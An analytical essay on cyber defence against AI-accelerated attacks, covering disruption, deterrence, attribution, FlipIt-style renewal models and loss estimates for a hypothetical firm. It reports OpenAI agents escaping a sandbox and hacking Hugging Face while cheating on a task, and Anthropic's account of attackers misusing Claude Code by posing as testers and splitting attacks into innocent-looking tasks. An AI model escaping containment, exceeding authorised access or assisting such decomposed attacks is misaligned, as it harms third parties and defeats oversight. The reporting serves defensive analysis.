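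Operating in attackers' networks calls for more caution than responding on a company's own network, where a mistake mostly hurts the company that chose to respond. Attackers work from machines that belong to other people. Seven of TrickBot's first 69 servers were infected household or office devices such as routers, and internet providers had to clean them without cutting off their owners. If software carried out the 43,800 takedowns in the second example and chose the wrong machine 1% of the time, it would disable 438 machines by mistake.

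The legality of an action may also depend on which country a machine is in, and attackers can make that hard to establish. A foreign government that discovers an intrusion can't tell whether a general ordered it or an autonomous agent entered the network while following a broader instruction. It may respond as if the intrusion was ordered even if it wasn't. Private companies would add to this problem if they ran such agents without government approval for each target.

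The doctrine therefore gives strong reason for long-running activity and, against automated opponents, some reason for speed, but little reason to let software choose its targets. The White House's plan to scale disruption with agentic AI could mean services that prepare takedowns for people to approve, or agents that pursue adversaries from network to network. Such agents would need wide permissions on machines the government doesn't own, and none of the operations described here depended on such permissions.

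### How to tell whether attacks fall

Governments could run something close to an experiment on criminal groups. Suppose police can disrupt 40 similar ransomware groups but have staff for only 20 at a time. They could choose the first 20 at random and leave the others for six months, unless one was about to endanger lives. Insurers and incident-response firms would count the victims of all 40 groups, so the police wouldn't be judging their own work.

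Suppose each half of the groups had been attacking 100 companies a month. After the disruption, the disrupted groups attack 60 and the others attack 130, because affiliates have moved. Comparing the two halves would suggest that disruption cuts attacks by more than half, although the total has fallen only from 200 to 190. Researchers would therefore need to track the total and follow individual affiliates where seized records allow it. They should also record how long each group took to recover. Small human teams can keep up if recovery takes months, as it may have for LockBit, but if it takes days, the doctrine works only with much more automation.

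States are too few, too secretive and too different from one another for this method. Before each operation, though, Cyber Command could write down what it expected the adversary to stop doing, for how long, and what would count as retaliation. A year later, an independent panel with access to secret intelligence could check those predictions and publish how many had come true. The panel should also examine a sample of cases in which the command prepared an operation but held back, since adversaries sometimes stop for unrelated reasons. If adversaries paused no longer after operations than after the command held back, or if retaliation regularly cancelled the gains, the case for operating continuously would depend on the intelligence it collects.

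## Whether deterrence and attribution can restrain AI-run attacks

Disruption temporarily takes away an attacker's equipment, whereas deterrence is meant to change the decision to attack. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* explains that deterrence depends on what attackers believe they stand to gain and lose. Halden's backups may defeat a ransom demand, but they deter the group only if it expects Halden to have them.

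Denial reduces what an attacker can expect to gain, and punishment increases what it can expect to lose. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) adds two restraints in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*. Entanglement means attacker and victim depend on each other, so an attack would hurt both. For example, a government whose exporters are paid through American banks has a reason not to wreck those banks. A normative taboo is a shared rule, such as not attacking hospitals, and an attacker who broke it would lose standing.

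Nye thinks the usual comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack, whereas governments expect to prevent only some cyberattacks, as with crime. The University of Oxford's *Does deterrence work in cyberspace?* summarises Nye's argument that the punishment doesn't have to be another cyberattack. A government can respond with trade sanctions or criminal charges.

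Nye also argues that difficulties with attribution hinder punishment but not the other three restraints. This is clearly right for denial, since a patched server keeps out attackers whether or not anyone can identify them. It is less convincing for taboos, because a government that can attack a hospital anonymously would lose no standing by doing so. The taboo would restrain that government only if its own officials accepted it.

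### The attacker's calculation

An attacker who thinks only about money could value one attempt like this:

```
value = chance of success × gain
        − cost of trying
        − chance of punishment × penalty
```

Suppose a ransomware group has a 1% chance of getting $50,000 from a company like Halden. The attempt is worth $500 before costs.

| Attempt | Chance × gain | Cost of trying | Expected penalty | Value |
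|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a skilled person, no risk of punishment | $500 | $1,000 | $0 | −$500 |
| By AI, no risk of punishment | $500 | $1 | $0 | $499 |
| By AI, with a 1 in 200 risk of a $100,000 penalty | $500 | $1 | $500 | −$1 |
| By AI against a hardened company, no risk of punishment | $50 | $100 | $0 | −$50 |

If an attempt costs $1,000, the group would leave Halden alone even if the police did nothing. If an attempt costs $1, a $100,000 penalty deters the group only if the authorities punish about one attempt in 200. In the last row, hardening has cut the chance of success to 0.1% and forced the group to spend $100 on computing for each attempt. If attempts still cost $1, the chance of success would have to fall below 1 in 50,000 before the group lost money.

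The one-in-200 figure assumes a separate penalty for each attempt, but courts often punish an attacker once for a whole campaign. A group that makes 10,000 attempts at $1 each can expect about 100 successes and $5 million. Even a certain penalty of $100,000 wouldn't deter it, so the authorities would have to seize the money or imprison the members. But more attempts also leave more evidence. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing who is behind it, the group has a 63% chance of being identified by the end.

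### How investigators identify an attacker

Punishment depends on attribution, which rarely rests on a single clue. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty at three levels. At the tactical level, technical specialists work out how the intruders got in and which tools they used. At the operational level, analysts combine these findings with the choice of targets and what they know about rival groups to judge the attack's purpose. At the strategic level, leaders decide who is responsible and how to respond. More time and skill usually improve the answer but don't make it certain.

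At Halden, investigators might find a server address used in an attack last spring, commands that stop every day at 6 p.m. Moscow time, and an odd phrase from an earlier ransom note. An attacker could fake any one of these clues, but would find it harder to fake all of them consistently.

AI makes several of these clues less useful. Programmers have recognisable habits, but code written by a model reveals less about the person who asked for it. Agents can also work all night, so their hours of activity reveal less about where their operators live. Some attackers use AI to confuse investigators. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* describes suspected Russian hackers who put AI-generated decoy code in their malware. It also reports that APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on tools, probably for a relay network that hides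 where attacks come from.

Otto reports that Google's investigators examined the system that turns patches into exploits and attributed it to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code. One comment was an instruction to put access keys in a configuration file instead of typing them into a chat. The investigators named no group or government, which seems right on such limited evidence. Russian speakers live in many countries, and anyone can ask a model to write comments in Russian.

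Fast agents leave a lot of traces, but these are more useful for reconstructing an attack than for finding out who ordered it. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from its logs, but the recorded actions did not necessarily identify who was behind it.

### What a model's provider can see

The company that runs an attacker's model may see more than the victim does, as happened with a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and reported that November. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 was using the company's Claude Code tool against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate.

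People chose the targets and made the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking the findings and approving the attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools that anyone can download, so a victim could have learned very little from the tools alone about who was attacking. Anthropic could see the group's accounts and instructions. Over ten days it banned the accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its public report doesn't set out the evidence, so outsiders can't check the most important step in the attribution.

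Banning an account is closer to denial than to punishment, because the operators lose a tool they can probably replace. Bans can still make their work harder if providers impose them quickly and often. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers more than 30 groups, so providers have many opportunities to do so.

Attackers can avoid this kind of detection in several ways. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that attackers already divide their work among models from different companies, so no single provider sees the whole attack, and propose an exchange where providers would pool what they know. An account can also mislead investigators. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who broke into a victim's cloud account and switched on AI services there. If an attacker runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a private machine, no provider can monitor its use. Attribution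 through accounts will therefore probably become less useful as open models improve.

### States

A stolen weapon design may be worth far more to a government than any fine would cost it, and governments rarely hand over their own hackers for trial. The United States has therefore relied heavily on indictments and sanctions against those hackers.

The most encouraging case involves China. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply.

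However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. China was also reorganising its armed forces around that time, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. In December 2018, US prosecutors charged two more men with stealing commercial secrets in association with Chinese intelligence. American pressure probably contributed to the decline, but it didn't end the spying for good.

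Jasper, in a University of Reading thesis, is more pessimistic, finding that retaliation, denial and entanglement all lack the capability, credibility and communication needed to change attackers' behaviour. Jasper recommends active cyber defence instead. That pessimism fits the record on spying better than the record on the most destructive attacks, which states have mostly avoided. Nye's view that deterrence works for some acts and some attackers seems closer to the evidence.

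Fear of exposure wasn't a strong restraint on states before AI, so AI may make them only a little bolder by making their involvement easier to deny. If Anthropic is right about GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group ran its campaign through an American company that could examine its instructions, so the operators either didn't expect anyone to notice or didn't much mind if someone did.

### Criminals

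Criminals are easier to punish if they live or travel where the police can reach them. Some of the best measurements of how policing affects attacks concern "booters", websites that knock other sites offline for a small fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack data with the dates of police actions. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, but an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with website seizures cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

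Warnings may also have helped. While Britain's National Crime Agency ran online adverts explaining that booters were illegal, attacks stopped growing in Britain but kept rising in the United States. However, booter customers are often young and inexperienced, so they are probably easier to deter than a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members.

Sanctions against one ransomware gang mostly led it to disguise itself. In December 2019 the United States sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group, making it illegal for Americans to pay its ransoms. Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to Evil Corp had switched to LockBit's ransomware, probably so that victims wouldn't recognise them and would still pay. AI should make this kind of disguise easier, because a group can have a model write new malware each time.

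Arrests and seizures seem to reduce crime for weeks or months, and an indictment alone does much less. AI could make the average criminal easier or harder to deter. It makes experienced gangs harder to recognise, but it also lets amateurs attack. Many amateurs live where police can arrest them and have a job or a university place to lose.

### AI systems whose operators intended no attack

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey rejects the word "rogue" because the system was doing its task and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, but he doesn't mean that the model had developed malicious goals. Either way, threatening the agents with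 prison would have been pointless. Hardening could still have stopped them, but only by blocking their attempts.

The public learned that OpenAI was responsible because the company announced it in July. California's law on advanced AI didn't require the company to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If OpenAI had said nothing, outside investigators would have had to start from the traces the agents left. OpenAI itself missed the attack for a week, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states.

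Two lawsuits test whether OpenAI is legally responsible for hacking by its AI agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued in September under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. The group cites a state law, AB 316, that bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

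California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI responds that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

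California wants a court order, repayment of losses, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe up to $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements to the public. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company much more than the penalties.

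Liability can deter an operator even though the AI system does not fear punishment, because the operator decides how to train, isolate and monitor the system. Suppose a better-isolated test network would cost a company $1 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a serious escape from 10% to 2%. If an escape does $50 million of harm, the network prevents $4 million of expected harm a year and is worth building. But if the company expects to pay only $5 million of that $50 million, the network saves it just $400,000 a year, less than it costs. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) objects to this kind of arrangement, in which the public pays to protect itself from a company's experiments.

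OpenAI has already changed its behaviour to some extent. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The announcement came after the states' letter but before either lawsuit. Fear of liability may have contributed, but so may embarrassment, a planned stock-market listing and a wish to prevent another escape. OpenAI also asked California to tighten the AI law it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be a way to hold back competitors.

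Liability could also make companies less open. If a company expects every escape it reports to lead to a lawsuit, it has a reason not to look hard for escapes. A duty to report would help, especially if companies faced heavier penalties for concealing an escape than for having one and reporting it promptly. Even then, liability does little to restrain operators whom nobody can identify or who have no money.

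### What deterrence changes for defenders

Deterrence mainly reduces the number of attacks, which can affect whether an adaptive defender is worth buying. If deterrence halved the number of intrusions, a defender that would otherwise save Halden $60,000 a year would save only $30,000, and Halden might reasonably do without it.

However, deterrence doesn't give Halden's engineer any more time once an intruder is inside. The attacks that remain may also be harder to handle. Suppose Halden faces 20 serious attacks a year, 16 by criminals and four by states or stray agents. If fear of arrest stops 12 of the criminal attacks, the share from states and stray agents rises from 20% to 50%. A response plan designed for a typical attack could then fit less well, even though Halden is safer overall.

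Deterrence needs very little autonomy. Companies and their suppliers can use bounded services for the hardening that deterrence by denial depends on, and prosecutors usually have months to study the evidence before they charge anyone. Automatic retaliation would be a mistake, because an attacker using a relay or a hijacked account could direct it at an innocent company within seconds. Halden can let software lock an account before anyone knows who is using it, but punishment should wait for a confident attribution and a human decision.

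### Testing deterrence on each kind of attacker

Researchers could measure deterrence by denial with decoy servers. They might set up 2,000 that are equally difficult to break into, and make a random half look well defended. If 40% of visitors who probe the ordinary-looking servers go on to attack them, but only 10% of those who probe the others do, the appearance of strong defences puts attackers off. Researchers would also need to check whether those visitors gave up or attacked someone else. They could keep the decoys running for years and compare the number of attacks before and after arrests or sanctions, separately for people and AI agents.

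To test attribution, several teams could attack practice networks, sometimes by hand and sometimes with AI agents. A few teams would be told to imitate another team. Analysts who didn't know the assignments would name the team behind each attack and rate their confidence. If they were right 80% of the time for attacks by hand but only 40% for attacks by agents, the chance of punishing the right attacker might roughly halve. The penalty would then have to double to deter attackers as much as before.

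Testing whether liability makes AI companies more careful requires an accurate count of escapes. Governments could require every company to report escapes using the same definition, and have auditors check a random sample of test records. Suppose companies that face heavy liability report five escapes per 1,000 long tests, and other companies report ten. If the auditors find rates close to those reported, liability is probably making companies more careful. If they find 12 per 1,000 in both groups, liability is mainly causing companies to underreport escapes.

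## When a fixed defence is enough: formal models and a worked example

Deterrence may reduce the number of intruders, but Halden still has to stop those who come. Whether barriers built in advance can do that depends largely on time. Winn Schwartau, who writes and lectures on security, proposed a simple rule in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A defence holds if:

```
protection time > detection time + reaction time
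```

Protection time is how long an attacker needs to get through a defence. Schwartau gives the example of a jeweller's window that breaks at one blow, so its protection time is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, which leaves the burglars 121 seconds to steal what they can. He doubts that anyone can measure a network's protection time, so he advises companies to assume that it is also zero and to work on detecting and reacting faster.

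That assumption is cautious, but it hides what hardening contributes. Suppose an intruder on Halden's upload server needs 60 minutes to reach dispatch. Monitoring software raises an alarm after five minutes, and the engineer cuts the server off 30 minutes later, with 25 minutes to spare. If AI lets the intruder do the same work in 12 minutes, the intruder has access to dispatch for 23 minutes before the engineer cuts the server off. To prevent this, Halden can either let software cut the server off within seven minutes of the alarm or build a barrier that takes longer to cross. Real intruders are often already too fast for an engineer who has to wake up and log in.

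AI shortens protection time most where that time consists of the attacker's own work, such as reading documentation or writing an exploit. Halden's hourly limit on billing records doesn't depend on that work, so it slows a skilled attacker as much as a clumsy one, unless the attacker finds a way around it. Fixed defences like this should therefore keep more of their value as attackers get faster.

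Schwartau's rule also assumes that the alarm goes off while the attack is still under way. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, turn the rule into a game in which the defender checks the system at regular intervals and can detect only attacks that have already succeeded. If the checks are frequent enough, the intruder keeps control after each attack for an average of half the interval between checks, plus the detection and reaction times.

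This result does not depend on protection time. Suppose an intruder attacks every 30 days, Halden checks every four days, and detection and reaction take a day in total. The intruder has control for an average of three days in every 30. Checking every two days would reduce that to two, while a stronger lock would change nothing. This understates the value of locks, because in the game every attack eventually succeeds, while in practice a good lock keeps some attackers out for good.

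Companies rarely publish the times needed to test the rule. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents from a public database that ends in 2016. They found an exact discovery time for 150, averaging 198 days, and an exact time to data theft for only five.

### Random renewal against an intruder who learns

Halden may never detect the intruder at all. In *FlipIt*, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) study this case as a game between a defender and an attacker who both want to control something, such as an administrator's password. Halden takes control by resetting the password, and the intruder takes control by stealing it. Either can move at any time, but each move has a cost, and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. Each player's score is:

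```
score = share of time in control − cost per move × moves per day
```

Suppose each reset takes the equivalent of one day of control off Halden's score, and each theft takes three days off the intruder's. The table gives the share of time Halden has control, with Halden's score in brackets, if the intruder responds in the way that maximises its own score. Both intruders know how often Halden resets the password on average, but only one finds out, after each theft, when the last reset took place.

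| Halden's resets | Intruder never learns when | Intruder learns the last reset |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | 39% (0.29) | 0% (−0.10) |
| At random, every 10 days on average | 39% (0.29) | 39% (0.29) |
| Slightly more often than every 3 days, fixed or random | 100% (0.67) | 100% (0.67) |

A fixed ten-day schedule fails completely against the intruder who learns, because they can steal each new password just after the reset. Halden's software could instead reset the password at random, with a 1 in 240 chance each hour. A reset is then no more likely on the tenth day than on the second, so knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the intruder predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that this intruder's best response is to steal the password at regular intervals, here about every 11 days, or give up.

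In the last row, the intruder gives up because each theft takes effort worth three days of control and gains less than that on average. Against an intruder who never learns when resets happen, resetting at fixed intervals of slightly less than six days would be enough, because the intruder would arrive halfway through the interval on average.

Halden can do better than a purely random schedule by waiting a minimum time before each random interval starts. Van Dijk and colleagues found that this raised the defender's score from 0.50 to 0.72 in simulations where a theft cost twice as much as a reset.

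An adaptive attacker therefore doesn't always require an adaptive defender. The software that resets the password runs for years, but it needs permission to change only that password and never has to work out what the intruder is doing.

The result depends heavily on costs. With purely random resets, the defender does best by driving the intruder out only if a reset costs less than about 85% as much as a theft. If AI reduced the cost of a theft from three days of control to one, the same as a reset, Halden's best random schedule would keep control only about a quarter of the time. To drive the intruder out again, Halden would have to reduce the cost of a reset too. If a theft cost 0.1 days and an automated reset 0.01, random resets averaging slightly more than one every 2.4 hours would be enough, for a score of 0.9.

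In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues suggest ways to make defence easier and attacks harder. Software can restore a virtual machine from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, while cleaning a physical machine means wiping it and reinstalling everything. A company can also split a cryptographic key among several servers, so that a thief has to break into all of them. They recommend resetting passwords at random times instead of following the common 90-day policy.

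Random renewal works this well only under some demanding assumptions:

- Each renewal removes the intruder completely. A new password on the maintenance account achieves little if the intruder has also copied the engineer's.
- The intruder pays the full cost every time. Someone with a reusable exploit may be able to return almost for free, so Halden also has to fix the flaw.
- Harm grows with time in control. This suits a spy who reads email for months, but an intruder who copies every customer record in the first hour has done most of the damage before any reset.
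- The intruder can neither predict the resets nor block them, so the software that makes them has to run somewhere the intruder can't reach.
- The intruder stops when attacking no longer pays. A government that wants one particular document may not.

Even when random renewal holds, it may also not be the best defence. Van Dijk and colleagues conjecture that a defender who learns about the attacker's moves could do strictly better, but they don't prove it. *PoolFlip* (2025) describes a version of the game for training learning agents, and researchers could use this version to test the conjecture.

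### What a year of attacks costs

FlipIt counts time in control, but Halden's managers have to budget in dollars. They could estimate the yearly loss like this:

```
yearly loss = attempts × chance of a foothold
              × chance of harm before containment × loss per case
```

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to compare AI companies' rules on dangerous capabilities, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. Splitting success into two steps, gaining a foothold and then causing harm, makes it easier to compare prevention with response.

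Suppose Halden faces 10,000 attempts a year. One in a thousand gives the attacker a foothold, and half of the footholds lead to harm before anyone contains them. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | Footholds | Harmful cases | Loss per case | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 5 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Safer code cuts footholds by 70% | 3 | 1.5 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
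| AI then makes attempts ten times as common | 30 | 15 | $200,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Halden adds faster response, so 10% of footholds lead to harm | 30 | 3 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Halden adds compartments instead | 30 | 15 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Halden adds both | 30 | 3 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The rise in attempts more than cancels the benefit of safer code. To get back to $300,000 through safer code alone, Halden would have to block 97% of the original footholds instead of 70%. That may be possible for one program, but it is much harder for a whole company whose employees can give away their passwords.

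Faster response saves $2.4 million a year on the open network, but only $240,000 once Halden has compartments. If an automated responder costs $500,000 a year, including the damage from its false alarms, Halden should buy it for the open network but not if it has compartments. A fixed defence is enough, in this sense, when stopping the remaining intrusions faster would cost more than it saves. Faster response also reduces the savings from compartments, from $2.7 million to $540,000.

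AI changes more than the number of attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven. AI affected the number of attackers, the attempts each one made, their chance of success and the damage they did, and none of these four factors had the largest effect in every case. Because the factors multiply, increases that look modest separately can produce a large increase in total risk. If all four rose by 80%, the total would be more than ten times as high.

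Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine attacks, and language models playing experts estimated it for the other eight. The paper's models also leave out how defenders would react.

### Attackers move to what remains

The table assumes that Halden can change one of the four factors without affecting the others, but real attackers respond to the change. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that when British banks began to require a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines and made more purchases where nobody checks the card. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not its size or speed.

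At Halden, safer code prevents seven of the original ten footholds. Suppose the attackers use stolen passwords to replace four of these. Halden then has seven footholds instead of three, and the yearly loss is $700,000 instead of $300,000. If 75% of the four new footholds lead to harm, because valid logins attract less notice, the loss is $900,000. Preventing 70% of the original footholds has then reduced the loss by only 10%.

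Weaknesses also tend to occur together. Suppose half of the original 10,000 attempts hit well-kept servers, where 0.02% give a foothold and 20% of footholds lead to harm. The other half hit neglected servers, where the figures are 0.18% and 80%. The simple averages are still 0.1% and 50%, but Halden now has 7.4 harmful cases a year instead of five, because the servers that are easiest to enter are also the ones where a foothold is most likely to lead to harm. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack.

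Attackers can also investigate their options before choosing one. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine a terrorist with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A defender who multiplies probabilities would expect B and spend everything on stopping it. But if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the terrorist will switch to A. In their example, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the money between the two saves 576,000. Computer attackers can often do this research easily by testing an exploit on their own copy of the software.

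Dependence between the factors can help defenders too. If hardening makes attacks unprofitable, some attackers stop trying, so attempts fall along with footholds.

Halden can respond to attackers who change their methods without an agent that adapts during an attack. Böhme and Moore simulate a defender who faces 25 possible threats and isn't sure which is the cheapest to exploit. The attacker always uses the cheapest one left unprotected. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose all protections at the start buys 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add protections after each attack starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a 53% return on security spending, compared with 31% for the first defender.

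People can make such changes between attacks, as slowly as they make ordinary budget decisions. But each successful attack in the simulation costs only $25,000, on an asset worth $1 million. Waiting for an attacker to reveal the weak point makes much less sense if the first attack could put the company out of business.

### A controller, a hospital and a cloud platform

For example, a small controller might open and close a valve at a waterworks. It has a few thousand lines of code, and a machine-checked proof shows that it accepts only signed commands and never orders an unsafe pressure. Even if attackers make ten times as many attempts, their chance of gaining a foothold through the attacks that the proof covers stays close to zero. They can still attack in other ways, such as by stealing the signing key or feeding the controller false sensor readings. The operators can renew the key at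 random intervals, and a mechanical relief valve limits the harm even if the software fails.

The controller may have to act within milliseconds, but it can do so by following a fixed rule. A defensive agent with permission to change the controller's settings would give attackers a way in that the proof doesn't cover. A fixed defence is probably enough here, if somebody checks the sensors and the hardware.

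A hospital with a scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches is in a much weaker position. The chance of a foothold will stay high until the hospital replaces the machine. Frequent renewal is impractical because each reinstallation takes a technician most of a day and delays patients. Compartments can help more. If the hospital lets the scanner send pictures to one server and blocks every other connection, it lengthens the protection time and reduces the loss per case.

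Someone still has to watch that connection and the rest of the network. The hospital could let software disconnect an office computer immediately. Clinical staff should decide whether to disconnect the scanner or a ward monitor, because stopping either one on a false alarm could injure a patient. If no security engineer works at night, the hospital has a good case for using an agent that chooses its own steps from a list of approved actions. Hospital managers would still decide in advance that patient care comes before protecting records.

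A cloud platform that runs strangers' code lets an attacker gain a foothold by renting a virtual machine for a few cents. The important probability is therefore the chance of breaking out of that machine into another customer's. A small hypervisor with a proof of isolation would reduce that chance, although timing leaks in the processor might remain. The loss from each breakout depends on how many customers share each computer and its credentials.

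This platform suits random renewal well because software can replace a virtual machine in minutes. But renewal removes only the current intruder. An attacker with a working escape can rent another machine and repeat the escape, at almost no cost, until the provider fixes the flaw.

There are too many attempts for people to judge one by one, so the provider needs fast automatic action. Most of that action needs only narrow permissions, since suspending one suspicious machine affects only one customer. Finding an unknown escape is harder and may justify a long threat hunt by an AI system. A large provider can have engineers on duty all night, so the AI system can report an escape to them and let them decide whether to shut down a whole group of computers.
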